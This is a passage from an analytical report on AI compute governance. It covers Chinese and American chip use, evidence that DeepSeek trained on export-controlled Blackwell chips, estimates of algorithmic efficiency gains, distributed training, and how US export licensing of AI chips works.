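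### Which chips American laboratories use

American laboratories use several makes of chip but publish little about them. As of June 2026, Ríos and colleagues found that Google trains on its own TPUs and that Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia chips. Public reports have linked OpenAI and Anthropic with Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither company discloses which chips it used to train each model. Ríos and colleagues also examined about 3,900 of the most downloaded open-weight models. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 and no sign of any particular chip for at least 40%.

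OpenAI has also announced its own inference chip, Jalapeño, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. But American companies can add new chips gradually while still buying Nvidia's, so they have never had to find out what they would lose by giving them up.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

American export controls have given Chinese laboratories less choice about which chips to use, which makes the controls something like a natural experiment. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese chips had 41% of the market, and Huawei made about half of those.

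Chinese companies have had the most success with inference. Zhipu AI says that it serves GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, at a cost per token comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia GPUs. The cost is the company's own claim, but Global Times reports that the model handled 62 trillion tokens in an anonymous test on foreign platforms, so the service worked at scale. In December 2026, DeepSeek released its software for serving models on Ascend chips and reported that each user received about 138 tokens a second in live use. At that speed, a 700-token answer would take about five seconds.

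Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work on one job for weeks. Huawei showed in May 2025 that its own engineers could do it. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes training a very large language model, comparable in performance to DeepSeek's R1, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model's calculations used 30% of the chips' maximum arithmetic capacity, which is respectable given that Dan Fu put many leading training runs at about 20%.

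DeepSeek had much more trouble. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese authorities had urged the company to train its next model, R2, on Huawei hardware. After several failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. The two results are compatible because Huawei's engineers knew the chips well and used simulations to choose a model design that suited them, while DeepSeek had developed its methods on Nvidia hardware.

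### What DeepSeek used to train V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and accounts of how it trained the model conflict. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported Huawei's narrower claim that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* cited two people in the semiconductor industry who said DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia chips for training.

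In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence from the models' weights in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills the network with random-looking numbers. The usual software generates them from a single starting number, called a seed, and the GPU divides the job among its processing units, so the number of units affects where each value ends up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* lists 132 units for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, and 148 or 152 for the newer Blackwell chips.

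Training changes most of these values, but some survive, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched for a seed and unit count that would reproduce the surviving values. iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 could not. The method also correctly identified the hardware behind all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

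This is very strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting weights on Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. It is weaker evidence about the training that followed, because DeepSeek could have created the weights on one machine and trained them on another, though it would have had little reason to do the whole training run on a different machine. Huawei's claim could still be true if DeepSeek used Huawei's chips only for a later part of the training.

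DePue found similar traces in five other Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The traces don't show where the chips were or who owned them. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* cites a Reuters report from February 2026 in which an American official said that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing the model, but some remained.

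### Models trained on Chinese chips

In June 2026, a Huawei-led group post-trained V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, and takes much less computing than that first stage, called pre-training. Later that month, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

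Two weeks later, the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Meituan said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

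Meituan has not named the chip. Outsiders think it is Huawei's Ascend 910C, but according to xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, they inferred this from clues such as the amount of memory. The amount of computing used is also unclear. The LongCat model card puts pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours", but 50,000 chips running continuously would reach ten million hours in just over eight days. Meituan may not have used the whole cluster throughout, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how much computing the model took.

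China Telecom has been more open. In November 2026 it livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips for three days while they trained a language model. In early December it released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion weights. Global Times reports that the company trained it entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei tuned the software and changed the model's design to suit the chips, which raised training speed by 15% to 30%.

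Together with Pangu, these models are strong evidence that large-scale training doesn't require Nvidia chips. LongCat-2.0 is also good enough to show that a model trained without them need not be much weaker. It is still unclear how much more the same training costs on Chinese chips, and how many of those chips a company can get.

### How many more chips it takes

Published estimates suggest that training takes two to four times as many of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips as Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* repeats a calculation by Chinese media that training a model with 2 trillion weights would take about 15,000 Nvidia B200s or 30,000 Ascend 950s. With older chips, it would take 30,000 H100s or 60,000 Ascend 910Cs.

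DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a higher ratio in May 2026, estimating that matching OpenAI's best models would take about 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek最新訓練模型晶片 押注華為*. Part of the difference may come from how people count chips, because each Nvidia GB300 module contains two GPUs. Neither estimate covers prices or electricity. If an Ascend chip cost half as much as an Nvidia chip, using twice as many would not increase spending on chips. Electricity would probably cost more, since Chan says that Huawei's large systems are less energy-efficient than comparable American ones.

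Supply is the bigger problem. Liang's 200,000 chips would be more than a quarter of the 750,000 units of one Ascend 950 version that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. World Journal reports that DeepSeek did not switch at the time mainly because Huawei was severely short of chips, and that Huawei lacks advanced memory and some other components. Chinese chips increasingly work as substitutes for Nvidia's, but in 2026 there were too few to supply every laboratory that wanted them.

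Switching also takes time. In *Part 1*, aiproem reports that people in Chinese AI circles say DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run well on Huawei chips. This is hearsay, and it concerns inference rather than training. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend 950s in 2027. This would allow a useful comparison, because the same company would have trained one generation mainly on Nvidia chips and the next on Huawei's.

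### Why the experiment is hard to read

Export controls are a poor test of whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, because they failed to keep Nvidia chips away from Chinese laboratories and also changed other conditions. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand banned Blackwell chips, and Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A good model from a company with access to either is evidence that the controls have gaps, but not that Chinese chips are an adequate substitute.

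Some Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Chan notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all documented large distillation campaigns. Distillation could make a model trained on Chinese chips perform better than its own training alone would allow, because part of its ability would come from a model trained on other hardware. Chan thinks distillation can help only so much, and he credits Chinese laboratories with innovations, including methods that use less computing power.

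Other differences make Chinese hardware look worse than it is. Chan says China's top models trail American ones by several months or more, but Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even so, computing power is a constraint. When MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder gave it 50 out of 100 and mainly blamed a shortage of computing power.

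Most of the evidence also comes from companies with something to gain. Shares in the manufacturer of Huawei's Ascend chips rose 10% in Hong Kong when DeepSeek released V4, according to Fortune. A Chinese company has good reason to announce that it trains on Huawei chips and to keep quiet about training on smuggled Nvidia chips. Failed attempts are less likely to become public, so the known successes probably make the switch look easier than it is.

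### The hardware lottery

All these moves are between similar chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei all make digital silicon chips designed to multiply large grids of numbers. Neural networks run well on them partly because researchers chose methods that suited such chips.

In *The hardware is the software* (2023), Laydevant, Wright and colleagues argue that the physical limits of digital electronics have shaped modern AI more than neuroscience has. Deep Blue, for example, played chess by fast search because its chips were good at that. In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet showed how well GPUs could train neural networks, and researchers later adopted the transformer, which relies on the same kind of arithmetic. Companies then built more chips for these methods. In 2020, Sara Hooker named this pattern the hardware lottery, in which an idea can succeed because it suits the available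 hardware, even if another idea would have been better on different hardware.

Lavdevant and colleagues illustrate the point with imaginary animals whose brains send signals by laser. They note that communication in the human brain uses nearly 35 times as much energy as computation. Sending information over long distances by light takes far less energy, so the animals' brains would probably have evolved a very different structure.

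If this is right, moving a model from Nvidia to Ascend chips is no evidence that it could move to analogue circuits or living neurons. But it also means that today's models are an unfair test of unusual hardware, such as Intel's Loihi 2 chips, because their developers didn't design them for it. Nobody knows how well a method designed for such hardware would work at scale. Lavdevant and colleagues point out that developing a leading AI chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so companies rarely try radical designs.

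A smaller version of the lottery may be under way in China. DeepSeek is reportedly helping to shape Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*), and China Telecom adjusted its model to suit existing ones. This makes Chinese chips more useful to Chinese developers but could also make models less portable, because a design that suits Ascend chips may run less efficiently on Nvidia's. The Business Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned of a split market, with Chinese systems running on Chinese chips and Western systems on American ones.

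### Chips built for one model

The most extreme way to fit a chip to a model is to build the model's weights into the chip's circuits. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* suggests this because it would save most of the energy used to read weights from memory.

The largest models are hard to build into chips because of their size. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. If each bit of Kimi K2's one-terabyte file took a single transistor, the weights alone would fill about 100 H100s, with no room left for arithmetic. The chips would also be useless for any other model, and developers often replace their models within months. Fixed weights therefore make most sense for a small model whose job rarely changes and that runs in a very large number of devices.

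Chips with a model's weights built into their circuits would change what export controls can achieve. A buyer could not use them to train a new model or run a more dangerous one, so they would be safer to sell than GPUs of the same speed. But the developer could not correct the weights after selling the chips. The chips also would not prevent theft of the weights, because the developer would still need a file containing the weights to design the circuits. And if older factories could make such chips well enough, a country could run a capable model without the advanced manufacturing that today's AI chips need.

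## How fast the hardware needed for a given ability is shrinking

The amount of computing needed to train a model with a given ability falls every year, as developers find better training methods and data. If it falls fast enough, someone with a few ordinary graphics cards could eventually train a model that once needed a data centre, and controls on data-centre chips would no longer stop them.

### How researchers measure the fall

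Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much training compute a fixed level of ability requires. If a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach a certain test score, and a year later a better-designed model reaches the same score with a quarter as much, training has become four times as efficient. In its 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI prefers the term software progress, because better data also reduces the compute needed.

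The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it and see how quickly the compute used to train them fell. Few models are suitable, because companies often keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy within a few years, so one unusual pair can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give an implausible 244-million-fold gain in a year.

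The alternative is to fit a statistical model of how ability depends on compute and date. This uses more of the data, but the answer depends on the model's assumptions. One such estimate, which the review's author had worked on, assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Companies' software differs a lot in quality, and Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

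### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The best-known estimate, made by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training.

Many later estimates are higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave about sixfold a year. The paper also compared models directly. Those results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable. After reviewing these and other studies, an author at Epoch AI guessed that the rate was around tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% chance that it lay between twofold and 50-fold.

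The newest estimate is lower, at a 2.5-fold fall a year, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines three estimates for training with one for running a model. Judging by the prices of open-weight models, and after allowing for cheaper hardware, the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year.

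Individual comparisons also support a rate of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In its review, Epoch AI calculates that this is a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The evidence is too weak to choose confidently between threefold and tenfold a year, which would compound over three years to 27-fold and 1,000-fold.

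### Better data

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and the design changes don't seem large enough to explain such a gap. Better data probably explains part of it. Developers now filter the text they collect, pay experts to write more, and use existing models to generate training material.

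Distillation can also save a lot of compute. The review gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore lets developers follow the leaders with much less compute than they would need to overtake them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

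Another part of the explanation is that some methods save proportionally more compute when a developer uses more of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this after finding that they could not account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for other methods and better data raised this to about 76-fold.

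They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023's training runs, which used around 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage.

The other gain that depended on scale came from correcting a mistake in 2022. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, which wasted a larger share of compute as training runs grew. The correction improved efficiency another 3.7-fold by 2023. With the smaller improvements, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally. For a developer using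 only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be just 20-fold.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 runs used tens of thousands of times more compute. The result also depends on how well the LSTMs were tuned, and the study ran no experiments on data. But the study gives a plausible reason why so few inventions could produce such large measured gains.

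In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion. In his team's tests on a small model, three methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold or more for methods that need large amounts of compute. One method that depends on scale is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its value wasn't obvious.

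DeepSeek-V3 shows how much computing such methods can save. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to its algorithms, and notes that the most important ones work best at scale. Even with these algorithms, the run would have taken a single H800 about 318 years.

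### Byrnes's critique of the headline rates

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the usual figures misdescribe algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably added up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year.

He uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to explain the higher estimates. A developer could have switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold as the runs got larger, the usual method would measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

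Byrnes also disputes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that progress had reached about fourfold a year, which would give a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some hardware gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, they may spend more time waiting for one another until its engineers fix the problem. If the company counts both the extra chips and the fix as gains, it counts some of the computing power twice.

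As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that hardware became 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms 5 times better, other software 2.5 times faster and data 8 times more effective. The split is a guess, but it fits his account. Together, the three factors other than hardware imply a 100-fold gain over seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

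Readers replied that Byrnes had left out a lot. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon, which the reader thought gave about a twofold improvement by itself. One of the paper's researchers answered that they had deliberately ended the study's coverage at 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x in response.

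Another reader objected that Byrnes treats training models to reason as a separate kind of progress, although it lets a small model match a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pre-training, though they needed more inference. Anyone who wants a given ability from fewer chips can use better data and reasoning as well as better algorithms. Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year is therefore too low for all of these combined, even if it is right for the part he measures.

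### From a data centre to a hundred graphics cards

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A consumer graphics card that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take about 32,000 years to do that much arithmetic. For 100 cards to finish in one year, the compute needed for the same ability would have to fall 317-fold. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the 317-fold drop would take ln 317 / ln r years.

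| Annual fall in compute | Where the figure comes from | Years until 100 cards could do it in a year | Years until one card could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 14 | 26 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's central estimate | 6.3 | 11 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's review | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A hundred top gaming cards would cost less than $250,000 at the 2025 price of under $2,500 each. Barnett says compute governance would probably become infeasible if, for example, a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer card. On these estimates, that could be less than five years away or more than 20.

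The slower rates may be more realistic if much of the past gain came from using transformers at larger scales. A 10²⁶ FLOP run already benefits from the transformer, so switching from LSTMs can't reduce the compute it needs again. Further reductions require improvements over current models. At 30% a year, Byrnes's rate for algorithms alone, the 317-fold reduction would take 22 years. At the nanochat rate, which also counts improvements in data, it would take about nine.

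The calculation also leaves out memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer stores several numbers for each one. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, the memory of 500 cards with 32 gigabytes each. The cards would also need faster links than home internet connections provide. Better methods might produce a much smaller model with the same ability, but the table doesn't show that they will.

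Cheaper hardware, by contrast, shortens the time. If the computing power a dollar buys also grows by 30% a year, a group with a fixed budget would need 4.2 years instead of 5.2 at threefold yearly progress.

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for 5.2 years, the largest runs would use more than 4,000 times as much compute as they do now, and the group with 100 cards would have caught up only with the frontier of five years earlier. A company that far behind would have no hope of selling the best model. But if a model from 2026 could help someone build a biological weapon, it could still do so in 2031, unless defences had improved.

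### How soon frontier models reach a home computer

Running a capable model at home is much easier than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run open-weight models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

In Epoch AI's newer figures, which cover open-weight models of any size, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is about the gap in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag was around three months in October 2025.

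Four months is too short an estimate for a home computer. Kimi K3's 1.4-terabyte file, for example, would fill 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The models that fit on one card still come from developers with large clusters, and Byrnes thinks small models keep improving mainly because they are distilled from better and better large ones. He would therefore expect small models to improve more slowly if controls stopped everyone from training better large ones. But controls on training would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

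### Training across distant sites

A group that can't assemble one large cluster might combine many small ones in different places. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips have to combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, the adjustments take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and sending them at 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If they combine them every 500 steps, sending the data over the same connection averages about a third of a second per step.

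In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1 on computers across three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/1,700 of a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have had two years to improve on this, but the frontier was growing too, so they would have needed to scale up very rapidly to catch up.

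A large distributed training run would still need many chips. They don't have to be in one building, which makes them harder to find, but distributing the run doesn't reduce the computation it requires. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent such runs. This could work because each site usually has to hold a full copy of the model.

### Whether limits on compute also slow research

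Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a limit on chips might also slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken the limit's effect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the total operations and hardware speed used in the original experiments for each of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the consumer card in the example above could do in less than five days.

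He then considered two possible caps on each project: the compute used to train GPT-2, and eight H100s. Either one alone would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which divides training among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

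Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. The compute used in significant experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research.

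These results are compatible with the finding that the largest gains depend on scale, because inventing something and discovering its full value are separate steps. Researchers invented the transformer on eight modest GPUs, and larger runs later showed how valuable it was. Under a strict cap, someone could still have the idea but might not recognise it as the one worth pursuing. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for measurements of efficiency at several scales, which would help show how often this happens.

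Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute matters much more. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the forecast, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at a rate g, then

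growth of the time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)g

where γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The 1 represents the direct effect of more training compute, and λ/β represents the better algorithms that come from more experiments. Both depend on g, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

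Using OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028, they forecast that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI had to succeed 80% of the time rather than half, the delay would be seven years. In this model, a treaty that stopped compute from growing would eventually stop progress.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, each trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts. This doesn't test the assumption that only compute limits research, which they acknowledge is contestable. In its review, Epoch AI also notes that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

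Tadepalli assumes nearly the opposite, that compute stays fixed while AI systems take over more AI research and the results make them better researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli says this is not a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other source. If research did accelerate like this, the times in the table above would be too long, and controls on compute alone might not slow the trend. Some proposed treaties would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

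### Brain-like AI on small machines

All these estimates concern neural networks trained in roughly today's way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from a very different kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI, and says that most people working on AI safety wrongly expect it to come from language models. He argues in his 2026 essay that, unlike language models, brain-like AGI wouldn't get its abilities from training data, and that an efficient version would need very little compute to learn from scratch.

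He also thinks researchers would find an efficient version quickly. He considers the history of language models weak evidence that once people know what they are trying to do, they soon get close to the best that the available data and hardware allow. If he is right, controls could fail suddenly, because a group with a few chips would need only the right idea.

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain makes this conceivable. It implies that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which is 1% of a frontier training run. The 100 graphics cards could do that many operations in a little over three years. At the top of his main range, they would need over 300 years. Neither figure includes what evolution did to prepare the brain for learning, and nobody knows the brain's learning method. The brain is evidence that learning can take this little computation, but a method that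 is efficient for neurons might be much less efficient on a graphics card, as Chirimuuta would expect.

The history of AI gives some reason for doubt, since the largest known gains have come from methods that work best with a lot of compute. The same might be true of a brain-like method. Even if it could learn from very little data, developers could probably improve it by also training it on human text, as they do with language models. Developers with large clusters would then still have an advantage, though a small group might already have enough compute to build something dangerous.

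In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to a different claim, that AI is far from dangerous because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive by applying Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives a 25% chance within five years. This method is very rough, but it is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a new paradigm must be decades away.

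Alexander also expects the leading companies to scale up a new method quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to build up enough compute, which they now have. He thinks the companies will ignore new paradigms while language models keep improving, then try the ideas they already have if progress stalls. In that case, the first powerful brain-like system would probably run in a large data centre rather than a basement, and chip controls could still affect who built it.

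That would not keep the method from others for long if it really needed little compute. A company could keep its weights secret and still lose control of the idea through a published paper or an employee who moved to a competitor. Barnett classes new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government confiscated a cluster of chips, researchers would still know how to do without one.

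## How chip controls work and what each one relies on

Governments can use chips to control AI in at least five ways. They can license exports, register and inspect data centres, set legal thresholds on training compute, check where chips are, and require chips to have built-in restrictions. Export licences and compute thresholds are already in force, and location checks may soon become American law. Registers are patchy, and most built-in restrictions are still proposals.

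### Four properties of today's chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it has four properties. It is detectable, because a frontier training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts. Compute is also excludable, because a supplier can keep a chip from a particular user, which is much harder to do with a file. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and find out how fast each one is. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate the main steps. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their smallest features.

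Chip controls rely on facts about the chip industry that don't follow from the nature of intelligence. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, so no inspector could find one from its electricity use. The vibrating metal plate that Wright and colleagues trained doesn't perform floating-point operations, so a limit in FLOP would mean little for it. Researchers can grow neurons without buying anything from ASML. Excludability, the ability to keep people from getting hardware, is the most robust property because every computer is a physical object, but it only helps a government that acts before people own the hardware.

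Compute could also lose these properties while AI still runs on ordinary silicon. If better algorithms let 100 gaming cards train a dangerous model, the cards would draw about 58 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast charger for electric cars. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic and hardware progress among the limits of compute governance, along with narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute. They also warn that controls give other countries a reason to build separate supply chains. They recommend exempting small-scale computing to limit the harm to privacy and other values, but that exemption would also cover a dangerous model that needed only gaming cards.

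### Export licences

A company that wants to export a controlled chip has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. The bureau rates chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A chip that did 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second would have the same TPP.

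The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling the H200 and similar chips to China from 15 January 2026. Until then, the bureau presumed it would refuse a licence. It now decides case by case for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and can read less than 6,500 gigabytes a second from memory. The H200 is within both limits, at about 16,000 and 4,800. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips exceed both, so the presumption of refusal still applies to them.

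The exporter has to certify that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, and that shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples to confirm that the chips perform as described. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. According to Mondaq (2026), when the buyer sells AI services, the exporter also has to verify that model weights won't be transferred without disclosure.

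The relaxation has had less effect than its terms suggest. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, had concluded that such sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. But they saw no sign that the sales were changing China's plans to replace American chips, even though one of the policy's stated aims was to keep Chinese customers dependent on those chips.

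Export licensing is the most mature of the five tools. The United States has used it against Chinese AI developers since October 2022. It relies on American companies and their suppliers having something that buyers can't get elsewhere, so it weakens as Chinese laboratories use more domestic chips. Smuggling also weakens it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The smallest frontier cluster in Barnett's estimate has 10,000 GPUs, about 2% of that number. Algorithmic progress makes the same amount of smuggling more serious, because each chip can contribute to a more capable model.

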